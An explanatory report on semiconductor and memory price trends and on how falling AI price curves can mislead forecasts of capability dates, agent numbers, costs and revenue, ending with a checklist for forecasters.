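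Transistors were still getting smaller and cheaper, so manufacturers used them to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and even an unlimited number of cores can't make it more than ten times as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law. Heat also remained a problem, and one projection was that by 2018 designers would have to keep up to half of a chip switched off at any moment.

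Specialised chips worked better for some kinds of work. A graphics processor does thousands of simple calculations at once, and neural networks consist largely of multiplications that can run side by side. AI has therefore gained much more from parallel hardware than most office software. These gains depend on the task, so an index of general-purpose processors would miss much of them.

### Did transistors keep getting cheaper?

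The disagreement is about the chip generations that came after 28 nanometres, a generation that reached graphics chips in 2011. The number once described the size of a chip's smallest features, and newer generations have lower numbers. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom design chips but pay other companies, called foundries, to make them. All four complained that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. A Samsung manager said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation and waited five years to move their graphics chips beyond 28.

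Intel, however, told its shareholders in 2015 that its cost per transistor had fallen 38% between the 22- and 14-nanometre generations. Processing a square millimetre of silicon had become 29% more expensive, but each transistor needed only 48% of the space, so it cost about 62% as much as before (1.29 × 0.48 ≈ 0.62).

Intel had published a different history of cost per transistor three years earlier. The table shows the annual fall in each version, as Flamm calculates it from Intel's charts.

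| New generation (year) | Intel's 2012 figures | Intel's 2015 figures |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm (2004) | 32% | 12% |
| 65 nm (2006) | 30% | 16% |
| 45 nm (2007) | 28% | 18% |
| 32 nm (2010) | 18% | 14% |
| 22 nm (2012) | 18% | 13% |
| 14 nm (2014) | – | 19% |

The 2012 version shows progress slowing sharply after 2007, whereas the 2015 version shows slower progress before then and the most progress in the latest of the six generations. Flamm thinks Intel probably switched from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density that ignores the extra space needed for wiring. Intel's next generation, at 10 nanometres, arrived in 2019, about two years late. Even if its transistors cost as little as Intel had forecast, the delay reduced the annual fall in transistor cost from 21% to 9.7%.

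Intel and the foundries' customers could both have been right, because fixed costs had risen so much. Printing a chip's circuits requires a set of patterned plates called masks. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres, where processing one wafer cost very roughly $6,000 to $10,000. A $14 million set adds $14,000 per wafer to the cost of a product that needs 1,000 wafers, which is more than the processing itself, but only $70 per wafer if the product needs 200,000. The cost of designing an advanced chip, which is also fixed, rose from less than $30 million to about $270 million in the ten years to 2014.

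A small company's cost per transistor could therefore rise while Intel's fell. The best-selling AI chips are now closer to Intel's position. In Epoch AI's data, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026.

### Where the price records end

Price series that Flamm assembles also suggest a slowdown, but the main ones end before the current AI boom.

| Series | Earlier change per year | Latest change per year | Data end |
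|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry wafers, adjusted for quality | −16% (2005) | −8% (2010) | 2010 |
| Intel desktop processors, hedonic index | −50% (2001–2004) | −3.5% (2010–2014) | July 2014 |
| Flash memory, Korean export prices | −27% (2005–2011) | −13% (2011–2016) | End of 2016 |
| DRAM memory, Korean export prices | −38% (2005–2011) | +2% (2011–2016) | End of 2016 |

The processor row is the most doubtful because it depends on the same Intel list prices that caused the dispute over hedonic indices. A simpler comparison avoids the regressions. Adams and Sawyer report that the average PassMark score of Intel processors priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. Performance at roughly the same price therefore rose about 11% a year, much faster than the 3.5% figure implies but far slower than in the 1990s.

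William Nordhaus's series on the cost of computing runs from manual calculation in the nineteenth century to 2006. It shows performance rising more than a trillionfold, but it ends only about two years after clock speeds levelled off. A forecaster who extended its trend would have missed most of the slowdown that AI Impacts later measured.

### Memory prices reversed

DRAM is the working memory in computers, phones and servers. Its price fell about 45% a year from 1974 to 1985, according to Flamm's index. The fall slowed to 25% a year in the late 1980s and 17% in the early 1990s, when trade disputes affected prices, then returned to 46% in the late 1990s. The return to faster declines shows that memory had not reached its physical limits by 1995.

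The flat prices of 2011 to 2016 had a more lasting cause, which was that memory makers were finding it harder to shrink DRAM. Micron told investors that scaling limits were slowing growth. Competition may also have weakened, since three companies had 80% to 90% of sales by 2011. Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, kept getting cheaper partly because manufacturers began stacking its cells in layers instead of shrinking them.

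DRAM prices then rose sharply in late 2025 as cloud companies built data centres for AI. Large buyers negotiate contract prices with manufacturers every month or quarter. In October 2025, the market research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for that quarter's rise in contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23% (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). Evertiq (2026) reports that the actual rise was 45–50%. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast from 55–60% to 90–95% (*1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs*, 2026). If that forecast was right, contract prices nearly tripled in six months.

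TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%. This implies that revenue per unit of memory rose about 4.5-fold. Some of that increase reflects a shift towards more expensive types of memory, so the price of an unchanged chip rose by less.

The most expensive type is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place next to an AI processor. A Micron executive estimated that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*), so each extra gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of memory for laptops, phones and ordinary servers.

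In October 2026, an older 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $27.50, up from $26 in September. A newer DDR5 chip cost about $52, more than twice its price at the end of 2025, according to Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). The article lists the DDR5 chip's capacity as 16 gigabytes, which is almost certainly an error for 16 gigabits. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so both types cost about $26 to $28 per gigabyte.

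HBM may not cost more than that. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price range of $24 to $44 per gigabyte ($3 to $5.50 per gigabit) for the newest type. At October's prices, the wafer space needed for one gigabyte of HBM could produce about $78 worth of DDR5. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to move capacity back to ordinary memory or charge more for HBM, although many have already committed their HBM output in long-term contracts.

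DRAM price rises are slowing. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports a forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM will rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter. Long-term agreements now cap prices for nearly half the volume buyers purchase, and computer and phone makers can't absorb much more. Some Chinese buyers are already delaying purchases, according to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026). Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reports that the price of the flash memory used in memory cards and USB drives has fallen for the first time in 23 months.

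TrendForce still expects DRAM prices to rise throughout 2027, by 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, for a total of 8–31% over the year. That range is probably too narrow, because the firm's forecasts missed by a lot in late 2025. New factories are unlikely to help soon. Rojas cites a Deloitte estimate that little new capacity will open before 2029 or 2030.

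### AI chips: lower costs and higher rents

AI chips have continued to improve faster than general-purpose processors did in the 2010s. In Epoch AI's data, the cost of computation has fallen by about a third a year since 2023. But measuring only arithmetic understates progress for some uses, because the speed of running AI agents often depends on how fast data arrives from memory or other chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore grew about 1.8-fold. Without matching data on what buyers paid, we can't conclude that the cost of running agents fell by the same factor.

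Rental prices for the same chip have both fallen and risen. In June 2025, Amazon's cloud business cut its standard price for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips by 25%. In January 2026, it raised the price of reserving such a server in advance by about 15%, from roughly $36 an hour to $42. The contracts differ, so the two changes don't form a proper price series, but they suggest that the market had tightened. It was still tight in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic paid much more for short-term capacity than it did under its long-term contracts.

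Demand can push up the price of computation even while better engineering lowers its cost, because new factories and data centres take years to build. In a hypothetical example, a unit of computation costs providers $1, and they sell 100 units at $1.10 each. A year later, better chips have cut the cost by 30%, to 70 cents, and the industry has doubled its capacity to 200 units. But AI has also become more useful, so customers would now buy 300 units at the old price. Providers can raise the price until demand falls to 200 units, perhaps at $1.50, an increase of 36%.

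When memory makers charge more for the same chips, their profit margins rise and AI data centres cost more to build, even though manufacturing costs haven't changed. At 2027 prices, the HBM in an AI chip with 288 gigabytes would cost about $7,000 to $13,000.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rises by half. This implies that spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9%. The 68% looks high, because spending on memory would have to more than double in a year when TrendForce now expects only modest price rises. Even if memory spending rose by less, part of the growth in AI investment would pay for more expensive memory instead of more computation.

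AI can become cheaper to use even when chip rents rise, because better models and software can get more work out of the same hardware. If a chip's rent rises 15% while its output of equally good tokens triples, the computing cost of each token falls by 62%. Such improvements may be one reason the rent rises, since customers will pay more for a chip that does more useful work.

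## When do price curves mislead AI forecasts?

A curve of falling AI prices can help predict what an existing capability will cost. Forecasters have also used price curves to predict when new capabilities will arrive, how much work AI agents will do and how much money AI companies will make. Those predictions need further assumptions, which can matter more than the curve.

### A good price forecast and a date that moved

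In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast of when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation training such an AI would take. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much, given falling computing prices, better algorithms and growing budgets.

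Cotra assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year. That assumption has held up well. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 30% a year over the longer run and 49% a year since 2023.

Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was much worse. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, Cotra's assumption reduces the computation needed 3-fold to 6-fold, while an eight-month halving time reduces it about 180-fold.

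Cotra had little evidence about algorithmic progress. The main study at the time covered image recognition and found a halving time of 16 months. Even if she had used that figure unchanged, the requirement would have fallen only 13-fold in five years.

The biggest uncertainty in Cotra's forecast was how much computation the AI would need, and even a perfect forecast of computing prices would not have reduced it. Her lowest comparison point was the computation a human brain does while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ operations, and her highest was the computation done by all the brains in evolutionary history, roughly 10⁴¹. On her assumptions about hardware and algorithms, the cost of a fixed training result falls tenfold about every four years, so without larger budgets it would take about 70 years to get from the low end of that range to the high end.

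Cotra's median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion, not new events.

The same problem affects price curves for AI models. The curve for a benchmark score begins when a model first reaches that score, so it can't show when a model will reach a higher one. Tasks that today's models can do only at a very high price are a partial exception. If a model can do a task with $50,000 worth of computation, falling prices will make the task affordable. But on some tests, scores level off well short of full marks however long the model reasons, and cheaper computation alone won't raise them further.

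### Two claims of a tenfold fall

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, he said the price per token had dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

Altman's example doesn't match the price lists. On the three-to-one blend, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o cost $7.50, a fivefold fall. Altman may have meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024 at $0.26, which was 144 times cheaper than GPT-4. But that would be a fall of about 40-fold a year, so it doesn't illustrate a tenfold annual fall well either.

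Altman's general claim has been more accurate. Roodman's average price decline since 2023 is 13-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found 5-fold to 10-fold. Both estimates include data from before Altman made the claim, so they only partly test it as a forecast.

Appenzeller deserves more credit. He published his tenfold estimate in November 2024, and later studies with much more data found similar rates.

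However, the price series he used could not have kept falling tenfold a year. In late 2024, the cheapest model that scored 42 on MMLU cost $0.06 per million tokens. At that rate, the price would have been about a third of a cent by early 2026, but the lowest input price in Du's data then was one cent. The average rate stayed tenfold because researchers kept adding newer scores, whose prices were still falling steeply. Anyone who applied that rate to one old capability year after year would have predicted prices lower than any provider offered.

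### Paying to test what will soon be cheap

In a May 2025 talk, Cottier drew a more cautious conclusion from similar data. Reasoning models do better when users spend more on them, so finding out what they can do is expensive. He suggested that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. Many people would soon be able to afford the same capabilities, so society might have little warning of their effects if nobody paid for the tests.

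This argument doesn't depend on exactly how fast prices fall. Suppose a tester finds that a model can do something dangerous for $1,000 per attempt. Two years later, an attempt would cost $10 if the price fell tenfold a year, or $40 if it fell fivefold a year. Cottier said it was unclear whether prices would keep falling so quickly, but a warning from the tester would be useful at either rate.

At Zhu's whole-market rate of 1.7-fold, an attempt would still cost about $360, and there would be less urgency. But the lowest price matters more here than the market average, because someone who wants to misuse a capability needs only one cheap way to get it.

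Access to a capability also depends on who controls the model. A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse requests or close accounts, but it can't control a rival's open-weight model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. If dangerous capabilities spread at the same pace as general ones, testers have only months to give a warning before those capabilities reach open-weight models.

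The price data come from popular tests on which many developers compete, so they are too narrow to support Epoch AI's stronger claim that, if the trends hold, any capability that exists today will soon be very cheap. A small model can match a larger one on such a test without matching it elsewhere, as Phi 4 did. A rare skill that few developers train for could stay expensive much longer.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

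Toby Ord is more pessimistic about what longer reasoning means for costs. Developers have improved recent models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the improvement came from models making good use of longer reasoning. He found that raising a score from 20% to 80% commonly took about 100 times as much computation per answer.

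A company pays once to train a model and can spread that cost over all its customers, but it pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. If a model reasons for 30 times as long, each answer costs roughly 30 times as much, however many customers there are. Ord concluded that the cost of reasoning would be a lasting burden and that AI would progress more slowly than many people expected.

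Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that the burden is temporary. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about the exchange, he relied on evidence, including data from FrontierMath, that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At those rates, efficiency gains would cancel a 30-fold increase in cost in about 18 to 25 months, and a 100-fold increase in two to three years.

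Denain and Ord are partly talking about different things, since Denain tracks the cost of one capability over time, while Ord looks at what the newest capability costs when it arrives. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell while the cost of running the record-holding model rose. A customer who can wait two years will therefore avoid most of the initial cost of a new capability, but one who always wants the best model will pay that cost with each release.

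To show that the burden is growing, Ord would need evidence that new capabilities cost more relative to the value of the work. METR's records suggest otherwise, because successful runs on longer tasks have not cost a larger share of human pay. Testing Ord's account of where the improvement came from would require a different comparison, between old and new models that reason at the same length.

Denain's argument depends on price data for long tasks, which are scarce. Most of the series that show prices falling 5-fold to 10-fold cover exam questions, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for repairs to real software is too imprecise to show whether prices for that work are falling as fast. The argument also assumes that the decline will last, but Roodman's data show it slowing the longer AI has had a given capability.

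On current evidence, Denain is probably right that the cost of any given level of reasoning will not stay high for long. Ord's point still matters for anyone budgeting for frontier models.

### From $50,000 to 12 cents, or to $30

The cost of achieving a given score falls more slowly as time passes, which can greatly affect a forecast. Suppose an AI system can do a task for the first time, at a cost of $50,000. In Roodman's data, the cost of achieving a score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table compares three ways of using those data.

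| Time since first success | 75-fold every year | Slowing to 4.7-fold by year two, then steady | 13-fold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 year | $667 | $1,330 | $3,850 |
| 2 years | $8.89 | $142 | $296 |
| 3 years | $0.12 | $30 | $23 |
| 4 years | $0.002 | $6.40 | $1.75 |

If prices follow the slowing path, the forecast that extends the steep initial rate is too low by a factor of two after one year and about 250 after three. The forecast that uses the average rate of 13-fold happens to come close in the third year, but it is too high before then and too low afterwards.

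The middle column is also uncertain because it assumes that the log rate declines in a straight line for two years and then stays constant, and nobody has good data on what happens later. If the decline keeps slowing, the task will cost more than $30 in the third year.

Converting prices into tokens helps check the forecast. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price of $40 per million tokens, $50,000 buys 1.25 billion tokens. Twelve cents buys only 3,000 tokens from Astra, or 100,000 from the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. For the 12-cent forecast to be right at current prices, a small model would have to do in 100,000 tokens what recently took a frontier model more than a billion. Thirty dollars would buy 25 million tokens from Luna. Doing the work with that many would still be a large improvement, but a much smaller one than the 12-cent forecast requires.

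The difference between 12 cents and $30 may not matter much to a buyer. If an expert has to spend $2,000 worth of time checking the result, the full cost falls about 26-fold on either forecast, from $52,000 to about $2,000 on one and $2,030 on the other. After that, only faster checking can save the buyer much more money.

### When chips are scarce

A forecast based on past prices assumes that suppliers can keep up with demand. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla questioned this assumption in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026). They estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025 if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The figure depends mostly on how much text the model has to read for each request.

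Estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. The upper estimates are based on the assumption that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta do. The demand range overlaps with the supply range, so demand might already have exceeded supply or might have been far below it.

The growth rates are more informative. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that demand was growing about 10-fold a year, while capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. At these rates, if capacity began at five times demand, demand would catch up in about 18 months. The 10-fold figure may be somewhat high, since Google's token count grew about 7-fold in the year to May 2026.

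Better algorithms could close much of this gap. If they cut the computation needed for equally good answers by a factor of three each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the best-value open models, the capacity to produce those answers would grow about 10-fold a year. That would help customers satisfied with today's quality, but not those who want the largest new models. Emberson and Sevilla therefore expected tokens from large models to rise in price and everyday users to move to smaller models.

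Events since then roughly fit this prediction. OpenAI's top list price rose with GPT-6 Astra and has only partly come back down, while the small GPT-5.6 Luna became much cheaper. Astra was also better than earlier models, so scarcity is not the only possible reason for its higher price.

Chip rents are clearer evidence of scarcity. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that rents at specialist cloud companies rose 48% in a year. A forecaster who expected the cost of computation to fall 23%, as its longer trend implied, would have been wrong by a factor of 1.9. If AI companies passed the whole difference on to customers, the price of a task that was expected to fall fivefold would fall only about 2.6-fold.

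Scarcity doesn't always raise the list price. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy times and encouraged them to use its models at quieter times. The interviewer in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, a conversation with the AI policy expert Lennart Heim, describes developers who see rate limits as a sign of a crunch. A price index would show no change when a subscriber pays the same fee for less use.

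The supply of chips is growing slowly. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more. Once enough new capacity opens, prices could fall unusually fast, as solar module prices did after the silicon shortage.

### How many agents, and at what price?

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its forecast on hardware instead of prices. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye took projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027, calculated how many Nvidia GB300 processors that memory would be enough for, and multiplied by the number of agents each processor can run at once.

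Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 million to 171 million agents could run at the same time on frontier models. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so each one supplies as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. Li and Bye use this ratio to get their headline figure of about 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers.

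These numbers measure how long agents run, which can differ greatly from how much work they complete. An agent may do an hour of human work in minutes, or run all night on a task and fail. Other ways of estimating the number of digital workers give very different answers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million in 2025, but a conversion based on the computing power of the human brain gave only around 100,000.

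Li and Bye's revenue estimate depends on prices. They assume that a fifth of the computing capacity serves paying customers at current prices, which would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, equivalent to $26,000 to $53,000 for each of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If the leading developers' revenue instead kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

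Current prices are unlikely to last, but the effect on revenue depends on why they change. If a new model needs half as much computation per task, its price can halve while the same chips do twice as many tasks. Revenue stays the same as long as customers want the extra work. If competition instead halves the price by squeezing profit margins, the chips do the same amount of work and revenue halves. Li and Bye don't predict that companies will earn these trillions. They consider demand the main uncertainty and warn that there could be a glut of agents.

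### Cheaper AI and larger bills

A fall in price can raise total spending if people buy enough more of the product. Economists call this a rebound, and its extreme form, in which total use of a resource rises because people can use it more efficiently, is known as the Jevons paradox. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls by a factor of F and the elasticity is a constant e, spending changes by a factor of

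F^(e − 1)

When prices fall tenfold, spending drops by 68% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises 3.2-fold if it is 1.5.

AI spending has grown. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, cites data from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Ramp customers' token use rose 85-fold and their spending on tokens rose 29-fold. Spending on the supply side has increased similarly. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

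It is much harder to tell how much of this growth came from lower prices. Over a shorter period, Ramp's customers used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much. Tunguz combines the token growth with a 43% price fall and concludes that a 1% price cut leads to 4.3% more use. But the spending and token figures imply that the average price per token fell by 58%, which would lower his estimate to 2.8%.

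Either number is probably far too high, because it is calculated as if lower prices caused all the growth. Over the same period, models also improved, more companies started using AI, and agents began to use far more tokens per task. *State of AI*, which compared different models on OpenRouter, implies an elasticity of only 0.05 to 0.07, but that is probably too low because the more expensive models are often better. The true elasticity could be above or below 1, so it isn't clear whether price cuts alone raise or lower spending.

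*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) argues that falling prices won't pay for the industry's investment. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but prices have fallen almost as fast, so cheaper AI does not by itself increase revenue. To offset that growth, prices would have to fall 18-fold a year, which is possible for a newly reached capability. But the average price that Ramp's customers paid fell by only about two-thirds in 22 months, because they kept buying newer and better models. Dubach's warning is reasonable for a company that sells an old capability, but total revenue depends on what customers buy next.

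### Checks for a forecaster

Anyone who uses a price curve to make a forecast about AI can catch many of these errors by working through a few questions.

1. Can any model already do the task, at any price? If not, the curve can't give a date.
2. How long ago did a model first do it? A rate measured in the first few months should slow down in the forecast, and an average rate should not be applied to an old capability.
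3. Does the forecast concern the cheapest way to do something or what most customers pay? Those prices can fall at very different rates.
4. How many tokens would the forecast price buy? If that seems too few for the task, the forecast needs a reason to expect cheaper tokens or shorter work.
5. What would the task cost if the AI were free? The answer limits how much any fall in AI prices can save.
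6. Are chip rents, waiting times or usage limits rising? If so, the past rate may be too fast for the next year or two, and too slow after that.
7. If the forecast is about spending or revenue, where does the estimate of future use come from? A price curve doesn't supply one.
8. How long is the price record? About three years of detailed AI prices can't support a narrow margin of error for a forecast that looks further ahead than that.
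9. What would the same method have predicted a year ago? For FrontierMath scores, a fitted line would have missed the sharp fall of mid-2026.
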